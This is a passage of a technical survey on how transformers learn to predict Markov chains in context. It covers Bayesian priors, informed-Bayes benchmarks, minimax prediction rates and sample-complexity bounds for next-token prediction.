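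The other prior was hierarchical. It first draws a base distribution, then a row for each most recent token, centred on the base, and finally a row for each pair of tokens, centred on the row of the more recent one. If the centre $p$ were known, the posterior mean for a pair $u$ would be

$$\frac{N_u(m)+\eta\,p(m)}{N_u+\eta},$$

where $\eta$ controls how closely the rows cluster around their centre. Chen and Goodman discuss the same form, in which the added counts follow the distribution for the shorter history. In the experiments $\eta$ was 5. If the row of the recent token gives A a probability of 0.5, two observations of A raise the estimate to $(2+2.5)/7\approx0.64$. In practice the centre is unknown, and averaging over it leaves no simple formula for the Bayes-optimal prediction.

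All three kinds of model performed about equally well under this prior and clearly better than every add-constant rule, even though the construction had only two trainable parameters, one $\beta$ for each lag. They spread attention over partial matches even when a start token was available. Soft matching therefore accounts for most of the trained models' gain. The comparison included no Bayes-optimal predictor for this prior, so it is unclear how close the models came to the best possible prediction.

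The trained models gave more weight to a match on the recent token than on the older one. This fits the prior, because histories with the same recent token have rows with the same centre. D'Angelo and colleagues don't prove that these weights are optimal, and leave open which parameters minimise the population loss under either prior. With independent rows, this question matters only without a start token, because the add-constant limit above is already Bayes-optimal.

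A theorem explains why the second layer should compare tokens only for equality. If the prior and the initial weights are symmetric across tokens, gradient flow preserves that symmetry. If the first layer also copies correctly, each block of the second layer's matrix remains a multiple of the identity plus a constant, and the softmax cancels the constant. The theorem doesn't determine the multiples, so it doesn't show how much smoothing the model will learn.

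### A benchmark for related rows

Feder and Urbanke (October 2026) address the missing benchmark by designing sources with related rows for which they can compute the Bayes-optimal prediction numerically. They call this predictor informed Bayes. If $h$ stands for everything the rows have in common, the predictor assigns the prompt the probability

$$Q(x_1,\dots,x_t)=\mathbb E_h\Big[P(x_1\mid h)\prod_a P(\text{tokens that followed } a\mid h)\Big],$$

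and the probability of a next token $b$ is $Q(x_1,\dots,x_t,b)/Q(x_1,\dots,x_t)$. The average over $h$ lies outside the product, so transitions out of one token also affect predictions after other tokens. With independent rows and nothing shared, each row's observations would affect only that row.

In the shared-base source, $h$ includes a base distribution over 64 randomly ranked tokens, whose probabilities fall off as a power of rank. To make each row, the researchers draw $L$ random probability vectors, multiply them entry by entry with the base, and normalise the result. With $L=0$, all rows equal the base and the tokens are independent. As $L$ grows, the rows concentrate on fewer tokens and differ more from one another. In other sources, each token encodes a pair of values from two independent chains. The code is either fixed throughout training or, as in the experiment described earlier,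 hidden and different for each sequence.

Feder and Urbanke measure a predictor's regret as its KL divergence from the true row, in bits. When the test sequences come from the training prior, the difference in regret between a transformer and informed Bayes equals the average KL divergence between their predictions, so a small difference means that the predictions nearly agree. Where there were two training runs, the table gives both.

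| Source | Two layers | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a fixed code, largest gap | 0.124 | 0.044 and 0.049 (four layers) |
| Pairs with a hidden code, after 1,024 tokens | 0.105 and 0.096 | 0.0024 and 0.0018 (eight layers) |
| Shared base, largest gap after 64 tokens | 0.217 and 0.220 | 0.0066 and 0.0037 (eight layers) |

The improvement from two to eight layers is large, but the eight-layer models are also four times as wide, have almost 50 times as many parameters, and saw four times as many training sequences. More training alone doesn't explain the improvement, since two-layer models trained on the larger number of sequences with the hidden code still had gaps of 0.091 and 0.082 bits. The comparison can't separate the effects of depth and width.

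Even the best models have larger gaps when the evidence is ambiguous. With the hidden code, their gaps were 0.025 and 0.022 bits after 256 tokens, about ten times as large as after 1,024. Informed Bayes averages over about 259 million possible codes. After 256 tokens, the prompt rules out many codes but does not yet identify the right one, so a network has to approximate a complicated average.

The shared-base results also show that the larger models learned more than soft matching. In a first-order chain, a single soft-matching head can only mix the observed transitions with overall token frequencies. When a token appears for the first time, the head can use only the frequencies, and its predictions can be much worse than those of the eight-layer models in the earlier test on unseen rows. Those models must therefore have inferred something about the base distribution. On a control source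 whose rows share no base, the optimal prediction for new tokens is uniform, and a trained transformer came within about 0.0005 bits of it. Predicting from token frequencies in the same situation added 0.07 to 0.41 bits of loss.

### Predictions outside the training distribution

Agreement on familiar sequences could come from many different computations, so Feder and Urbanke also changed the source without retraining the models. In one test, they took pairs with a fixed code and randomly relabelled the 64 tokens. The sequence was still a Markov chain and no harder to predict in principle, but under the code from training, the two values no longer followed independent chains. If $U,V$ are the current values under that code and $U',V'$ the next ones, then informed Bayes, which can fit only two independent chains, is left with a regret of

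$$H(U'\mid U)+H(V'\mid V)-H(U',V'\mid U,V)$$

however long the prompt is.

For chains with $L=4$, this formula predicts a regret of 2.237 bits in the limit of an endless prompt. After the 1,024 tokens of the test, informed Bayes had a regret of 2.299 bits, compared with 2.309 for the two-layer transformer and 2.300 and 2.305 for two four-layer models. A predictor that counted transitions between all 64 tokens would eventually learn the relabelled chain. The transformers instead shared the persistent error of informed Bayes, which is good evidence that they had built the factorisation into their weights. Agreement was weaker early in the prompt, where the two-layer model was 0.209 bits worse than informed Bayes after 32 tokens.

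Another test replaced the transition matrix of one or both values after 256 tokens. Because informed Bayes treats the values separately and identically, its extra regret should be twice as large for two new matrices as for one. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's extra regret was 0.173 bits for one new matrix and 0.350 for two. Any predictor that handles the two values separately and symmetrically would show this doubling, so it is stronger evidence for the factorisation than for Bayesian updating. Better evidence for Bayesian updating comes from the regrets themselves, which with two new matrices were 0.416 bits for the transformer and 0.417 for informed Bayes.

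To find out when the order of tokens becomes useful, Feder and Urbanke trained pairs of models on the shared-base source, one on normal sequences and one on shuffled ones. With $L=3$ and 64 tokens, knowing the order reduced the loss by 0.263 bits per prediction for the transformer and 0.262 for informed Bayes. With $L=0$, order carries no information, and looking for it slightly increases the loss. After 32 tokens, this increase was about twice as large for the transformers (0.061 to 0.067 bits) as for informed Bayes (0.031 bits).

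The coin experiments show a clearer failure to match the Bayesian prediction. A transformer trained only on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 received sequences that switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 flips. At one point, its average regret was 0.174 bits lower than that of informed Bayes, which is optimal only for the training prior. Each flip multiplies or divides the posterior odds between the two biases by four. Long sequences with nearly equal numbers of heads and tails are extremely rare in training, so training did little to teach the network the correct response to them. The model trained on all biases stayed within 0.009 bits of informed Bayes in the same kinds of test.

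Feder and Urbanke suggest that attention selects and accumulates the relevant counts, while the feed-forward layers learn to turn those counts into predictions that suit the prior. This is only a hypothesis, because they measured predictions and did not examine the circuits. They acknowledge that matching losses doesn't establish that a network computes a posterior.

In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) give another reason for caution, which is that different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. Someone certain that a coin is fair and someone who thinks it has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, both give heads a probability of 1/2 on the first flip. Their predictions differ only after they see the result. Aswadi and colleagues therefore have the trained transformer continue a prompt many times and calculate the coin's bias,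 or the chain's transition matrix, from each completed sequence. The spread of the results approximates the network's posterior, and starting from an empty prompt gives its prior. The method requires the network's output to behave like sequences from a randomly drawn source, which is only approximately true after training. After five heads in 32 coin flips, the recovered posterior closely matched the exact one. In transformers trained on a finite set of Markov kernels, the recovered beliefs shifted from memorising to estimating as the number of kernels grew, a shift that earlier studies had found by comparing predictions.

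## How long the prompt and how large the training set must be

A longer prompt gives more evidence about the transition kernel that generated it, while more training sequences help the network learn what all sequences share. Dependence between tokens affects how informative each kind of data is.

### Observations per history

An order-$k$ chain over $S$ tokens has $S^k$ possible histories, and a prompt of $T$ tokens contains $T-k$ transitions. With five tokens and a 64-token prompt, each history occurs about 2.5 times on average at order 2 and 0.5 times at order 3. If histories are equally common and roughly independent, the chance that the prompt's final history has not occurred earlier is 8% at order 2 and 61% at order 3. The count estimator then has no observed transitions from that history, which is one reason it did badly on short prompts in the experiments by D'Angelo and colleagues.

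A predictor that knows the parents needs far less data. The table assumes five tokens and an oldest parent at lag 5.

| Parents | Histories | Observations per history in 64 tokens | Observations per history in 1,024 tokens | Tokens needed for an excess loss of 0.05 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 204 | 290 |
| 2 | 25 | 2.4 | 41 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 125 | 0.5 | 8 | 7,200 |
| 5 (every lag) | 3,125 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 180,000 |

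The last column comes from a short calculation. For $n$ independent draws from one distribution, the lowest achievable excess loss is about $(S-1)/(2n)$ nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), a classical result that Han, Jana and Wu cite in *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap* (2021). A history $u$ with stationary probability $\mu(u)$ provides about $T\mu(u)$ draws, and it is the current history with probability $\mu(u)$. Its contribution to the average excess loss is therefore

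$$\mu(u)\cdot\frac{S-1}{2T\mu(u)} = \frac{S-1}{2T},$$

whether the history is common or rare. Rare histories are hard to estimate, but the predictor seldom needs them. With $H$ histories the total is $H(S-1)/(2T)$. In the task of Nichani and colleagues the last token is uniform, so this cancellation fails and rare rows raise the average loss.

Having to find the parents adds much less to the prediction loss than having to estimate the kernel. Suppose two parents lie among the last 20 lags, which leaves 190 possible pairs. A predictor can run one estimator for each pair and average the probabilities they assign to the whole sequence. The average is at least 1/190 of the probability from the correct pair, so not knowing the parents adds at most $\log_2 190 \approx 7.6$ bits of loss over the entire sequence. Over 1,000 tokens that is less than 0.008 bits per prediction, whereas estimating the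 25 rows still adds about 0.07 bits per prediction at the end of the prompt. This argument ignores computation, and it requires the parents to be at the same lags at every position. On an irregular graph that changes with each sequence, every position has its own unknown parents, and one sequence provides only one observation per position.

### The best guarantee from one prompt

Han, Jana and Wu ask how well any predictor can do if it must work for every chain. Their measure is the minimax prediction risk,

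$$\min_f\,\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_T)\,\|\,f(x_1,\dots,x_T)\big),$$

the excess loss of the best predictor on the chain that is worst for it. The chain starts from its stationary distribution, and the theorem makes no assumption about how quickly it forgets its past. For three or more tokens, and prompts longer than a constant times $S^2$, the risk is

$$\frac{S^2}{T}\log\frac{T}{S^2}$$

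up to constant factors. For two tokens it is $(\log\log T)/T$. For order $k$, *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap* replaces $S^2$ with $S^{k+1}$, which is roughly the number of free probabilities in the kernel. (A later tutorial by Han and Wu, *Next-symbol Prediction from Compression*, prints $S^k$ instead, which contradicts its own first-order result.)

No transformer can beat this rate on every chain, whatever its size or training. A transformer can do better on average over a prior, because typical kernels are easier to estimate than the worst one.

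The logarithm comes from slow chains. Suppose one of three tokens is lazy, so the chain leaves it with probability $1/T$ per step and returns to it equally rarely. On about 18% of prompts, the chain starts at the lazy token, leaves it once and never returns. The departure is equally likely at any step, so the number $m$ of tokens that provide evidence about the other two rows is uniform from 1 to $T-1$. The excess loss is of order $1/m$, and averaging over these values of $m$ gives $(\log T)/T$.

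Han and Wu also describe a simple predictor that achieves the rate for a vocabulary of three or more tokens. It averages the add-one estimates computed from the last token, the last two tokens, and so on up to the whole prompt. For any sequence, a predictor that adds a suitable constant to each count has a total loss that exceeds that of the best fixed kernel by at most about $\frac{S(S-1)}{2}\log T$. Because the chain is stationary, a prediction from the last $t$ tokens is as good on average as a prediction after the first $t$. Averaging over all $t$ therefore divides this total excess by $T$, and the proof does not require the chain to mix.

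Faster chains can remove the logarithm. For a reversible chain, one that looks statistically the same run backwards, the spectral gap $\delta$ is one minus the largest absolute eigenvalue of the transition matrix other than the eigenvalue 1. A small gap means a long memory. With two tokens, the risk for chains with a gap of at least $\delta$ is of order

$$\frac1T\max\big\{1,\;\log\log\min(T,1/\delta)\big\},$$

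so the simple rate $1/T$ holds exactly when the gap stays above a constant. For larger vocabularies, Han and Wu give a sufficient condition under which the plain add-one rule reaches $S^2/T$. The vocabulary must be at least of order $\log T\log\log T$ and the gap at least of order $(\log T)^2/S$. With constants of 1 and a prompt of 1,024 tokens, that requires at least 48 tokens in the vocabulary, more than most experiments in this area use.

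### When dependent tokens are worth less

Predicting the next token is a different problem from estimating the whole kernel. A chain that almost never changes state is easy to predict, but a prompt may contain no information about most rows of its kernel. Estimates of all rows, such as those in the second theorem of Nichani and colleagues, need assumptions that rule out such chains.

Each time a history recurs in the prompt, the next token is a fresh draw from the same row. Dependence between tokens therefore affects the estimate of that row mainly through how often the history occurs. For example, neighbouring tokens are strongly dependent in a two-token chain that keeps its state with probability 0.9 and independent in one that keeps it with probability 0.5, but 1,000 tokens from either chain give about 500 draws from each row.

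A common proof technique keeps only one observation per mixing time, the number of steps after which the starting state hardly matters. In the first chain, the influence of the start falls below 1/4 after seven steps, so this technique would discard six sevenths of the transitions. Yüksel, Even and Flammarion discuss the problem for continuous-valued sequences in *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024). They build on a 2018 result by Simchowitz and colleagues, who found that the error for first-order linear systems does not grow as mixing slows, and can even shrink. The simplest case is $x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+\text{noise}$, where $x_t$ is a single number. The least-squares estimate of $a$ has variance of about $(1-a^2)/T$, which is $1/T$ when $a=0$ and only $0.19/T$ when $a=0.9$. A slower system produces larger values of $x_t$, which make $a$ easier to estimate against the same noise.

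In other tasks dependence does shorten the prompt. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, study in-context linear regression, where a prompt lists input vectors with their noisy outputs and the model must predict the output for one more input, the query. If the inputs are weakly correlated with one another and the query is independent of them, $\ell$ examples are worth

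$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\sigma^2}{q+\sigma^2}\,\ell$$

independent ones. Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $q$ is the sum of an input's squared correlations with all inputs, including itself, averaged over positions. For independent inputs $q=1$. If the correlation at distance $n$ is $0.8^n$, then $q$ is about 4.6, and 1,000 examples are worth 220 without noise and 360 with $\sigma^2=1$. Noise raises the figure because each example's noise is independent, so even a redundant input helps to average it out. (The measure for trees gives only 111 for the same decay, because it adds up the correlations themselves instead of their squares.)

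Letey and colleagues derived the formula for a simplified linear-attention model and compared it with simulations of three attention architectures. In all three, the error on correlated prompts closely matched the error on independent prompts of the effective length. They tested only exponentially decaying correlations, and the theory can fail when correlations span much of the prompt.

When the query was also correlated with the prompt, the error fell instead. It fell modestly for linear attention and much more for softmax attention, probably because the latter can give more weight to the examples most relevant to the query.

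The regression formula doesn't transfer directly to Markov kernels, but a similar distinction applies. Take a two-token chain that switches with probability 0.01 in either direction. In 37% of 100-token sequences, it never switches. If the last token is a separate uniform draw, it is the unseen token in half of these cases, so about 18% of prompts contain no transition out of their last token. If the last token comes from the chain itself, such a transition is missing only when the first switch occurs at the final step, which happens in about 0.4% of prompts. The uniform last token in the theorem of Nichani and colleagues therefore makes chains that rarely switch harder than they are in ordinary prediction.

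### Learning from many dependent sequences

A separate question is how well a predictor fitted to a finite training set works on new sequences. In *On the Sample Complexity of Next-Token Prediction*, Yüksel and Flammarion (2025) analyse empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the predictor with the lowest training loss, for order-$k$ Markov data. They assume that the logits, the scores before the final softmax, are bounded and change smoothly with the parameters. The prediction error on the training data then falls at the optimal rate as the number of tokens grows. The bound for new data has an extra term that depends on mixing, though they discuss how it might be avoided.

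Their rates depend on the complexity of the class of predictors, so the error need not grow exponentially with the order. For example, a model with linear logits adds one contribution from each of the last $k$ tokens. With a vocabulary of five tokens and order 5, it has 125 weights, whereas a full kernel has 12,500 free probabilities. But linear logits can't represent kernel B from the section on fixed distances, where the next token depends on whether the two parents differ.

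Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, bound the generalisation gap, the expected difference between test loss and training loss. They consider $N$ independent sequences of length $T$ from one Markov process, and a model that reads the last $M$ tokens and has logits between $-B$ and $B$. If the weights carry $I$ nats of mutual information about the training data, the gap is at most

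$$\big(2B(1+2M)+\log S\big)\sqrt{\frac{\tau\, I}{2NT}}.$$

$\tau$ is a form of mixing time. It is 4 for independent tokens and about 28 for the chain that keeps its state with probability 0.9, so that chain needs about seven times as many tokens for the same guarantee. The factor containing $M$ arises because each token appears in its own prediction and in the windows of the next $M$ predictions. A refinement removes this factor by using the mixing time of whole histories instead of single tokens.

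For a one-layer self-attention model, Kavian and colleagues also bound the amount of information in the weights. They use a margin loss, which counts a prediction as correct only if the true token's score exceeds every other token's by a set amount. The resulting bound falls as $1/\sqrt{NT}$, up to a logarithmic factor, and grows quadratically with the window size, or linearly under the refinement.

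Their experiments match the predicted effect of window length but don't test the rate. They trained six-layer transformers on short stories with windows of 2 to 128 tokens. Longer windows reduced both training and test loss, but reduced training loss more, so the gap between them widened. On hourly temperature data in 20 bins, the test loss fell from about 0.82 with a window of 2 to about 0.73 with a window of 32, then rose slightly. The gap grew from about 0.07 to 0.17. A separate analysis found no reliable benefit from history beyond about 24 hours.

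These results concern one process, but here each sequence has its own kernel. Tokens at opposite ends of a sequence still depend on the same unknown kernel, so no finite mixing time applies to the training data as a whole. A million tokens in 1,000 sequences contain only 1,000 independent kernels. Treating each complete sequence as a single observation restores independence, but with $N$ sequences of length $T$, standard bounds then fall as $1/\sqrt N$ rather than $1/\sqrt{NT}$. Longer sequences provide more information about each kernel, but the network still needs a variety of kernels to learn the prior. Repeating the same kernels doesn't add variety, which is why networks can memorise a small fixed set of them.

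### Counting the weights

Other bounds ignore where the data come from and measure how flexible a transformer is. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, bound the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a model can label in every possible way by changing its weights. For a transformer with $L$ layers, $W$ weights and inputs of length $T$, it is at most of order

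$$L\,W\log(TW),$$

and some architectures come close to this. Input length enters only through a logarithm. For a two-layer model with 5,700 weights, like the one that Nichani and colleagues trained, raising the length from 20 to 20,000 tokens increases the bound by only 60%.

The lower bound shows why length matters. An input can list every possible pattern of $\log_2 T$ labels, one pattern per position. A single attention lookup then determines all $\log_2 T$ labels by selecting one pattern, and a deep network can chain many such lookups.

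The theorem assumes that the training inputs are independent, which fits random kernels well if a whole sequence counts as one input. It also assumes hard attention, which divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. A very sharp induction head does exactly this and returns the count estimator when the history has occurred before, but the theorem doesn't cover the softer matching that smooths the estimate.

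The output fits Markov chains less well, because Yang and colleagues study models that return one label, which is scored as right or wrong. On a Markov chain, such a model only has to name the most likely next token, so the correct answer is the same for rows of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.99, 0.01). The bound therefore doesn't limit the error in the estimated probabilities. The labels are also random, and in that case standard theory requires a number of examples of order VC dimension divided by the square of the permitted error. For 5,700 weights, 20 tokens and an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best possible, that is about 13 million sequences, ignoring constants.

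### Long sequences or many sequences

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, treat the number and length of training strings together. They assume that a teacher transformer computes the correct output exactly, and that a student transformer reproduces this output on $N$ uniformly random strings of length up to $K$. They then ask how often the two disagree on longer strings.

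Both transformers store every number in a fixed, finite set of values and have no positional encoding. Under these conditions, the comparison between them behaves like a machine that can move to new states but never return to old ones. It can change state only a limited number of times, so if teacher and student agree on all strings up to some length $C$, they agree on every string. On random strings over $S$ symbols, each symbol triggers the next change with probability at least $1/S$ until the machine reaches a final state. Henry and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the disagreement rate at every length from $K$ upwards is at most of order

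$$\frac{1}{N\,a(K)},\qquad a(K)=P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(K,1/S)\ge C\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(K,1/S)$ is the number of successes in $K$ independent trials with success probability $1/S$. The omitted factor depends on the sizes of the two networks.

Suppose $S=2$ and $C=20$. Strings of length 20 are informative with probability $2^{-20}$, so the guarantee requires about a million times as many of them as it would of very long strings. The factor falls to 20 at length 30 and is nearly 1 at length 50, so longer strings bring almost no further benefit. For some tasks, a matching lower bound proves that this trade-off is real. In the experiments too, a few long strings could achieve more than many short ones with the same total number of symbols.

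The theorem doesn't apply to random kernels, because the next token is random and no student can reproduce it exactly from the prompt. The restriction to finitely many values is a greater obstacle, because a count estimator must keep adjusting its frequencies as the prompt grows. If long blocks of A alternate with ever longer blocks of B, the frequencies swing back and forth forever, and a machine with a limited number of state changes can't reproduce this. The teacher in the theorem therefore can't be the count estimator for prompts of every length.

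A training set of 10-token sequences contains no evidence about a parent at lag 11, however many sequences it has. Sequences slightly longer than the largest lag seldom repeat a complete history, so they give the second layer few chances to learn to match histories. For a third-order chain over five tokens, the last three tokens appear together earlier in only 39% of 64-token prompts but in nearly all 1,024-token prompts. Cao and colleagues saw a similar effect with short training prompts. However, longer prompts can lengthen the unigram plateau.

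### Why experiments need less data

The minimax rate suggests that the prediction task itself does not require the enormous prompt lengths in some training theorems. For a first-order chain over five tokens and a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the logarithm in the rate is only 3.7, so the worst chain is harder than a typical one by a moderate factor.

Much of the excess comes from combining worst cases that rarely occur together. A proof may assume, as the lemma of Cheng and colleagues on estimating graph scores does, that every transition probability equals its lower bound, that the chain mixes as slowly as allowed, and that each observation takes its most extreme value. Some bounds depend much less on small probabilities. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024), the constant in a bound for prompts from a single chain depends on a minimum probability $p_{\min}$ only through $\sqrt{\log(1/p_{\min})}$,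 which is about 3 when $p_{\min}$ is 0.0001. The requirements in several transformer theorems grow with powers of $1/p_{\min}$ instead.

Random kernels seldom resemble the worst ones. Under the flat prior on two tokens, only 1% of kernels have a second eigenvalue above 0.9 in absolute value. For a 1,000-token prompt, the slow chains that determine the minimax rate switch with probability about 0.001 in each direction. Under the prior, the two switching probabilities sum to 0.002 or less in about two of every million draws.

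General bounds are also loose because they have to cover predictors that don't match the source. For the chain that keeps its state with probability 0.9, suppose the model stores two transition probabilities and its weights carry one nat of information about the data. The bound of Kavian and colleagues then guarantees a gap below 0.01 nats only with about 7 million tokens. The actual gap for a fitted table with two free probabilities is about $2/(NT)$ nats, where $NT$ is the number of tokens, so about 200 tokens are enough. Most of the difference comes from the rate, because the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{NT}$ and the actual gap shrinks as $1/(NT)$.

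Bounds based on the number of weights can also be loose, because symmetry between tokens and repeated positions leave far fewer quantities to learn than the network has weights. One of the smoothing experiments has only two. If the rest of the circuit is in place and the model fits the source well, classical theory predicts that fitting $p$ numbers to $N$ last-token predictions gives an excess loss of about $p/(2N)$ nats. Two numbers would then need only about 100 sequences for an excess of 0.01 nats.

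Finding that circuit by gradient descent can take far more data. D'Angelo and colleagues trained for a million steps with 32 sequences per step, which is 32 million sequences if none repeats. Chen and colleagues used only 9,000 sequences but repeated them for tens of thousands of epochs. Neither number is a measured minimum, because both reflect how long the optimisation ran, including any plateaus, as well as how much information is needed to identify the solution.
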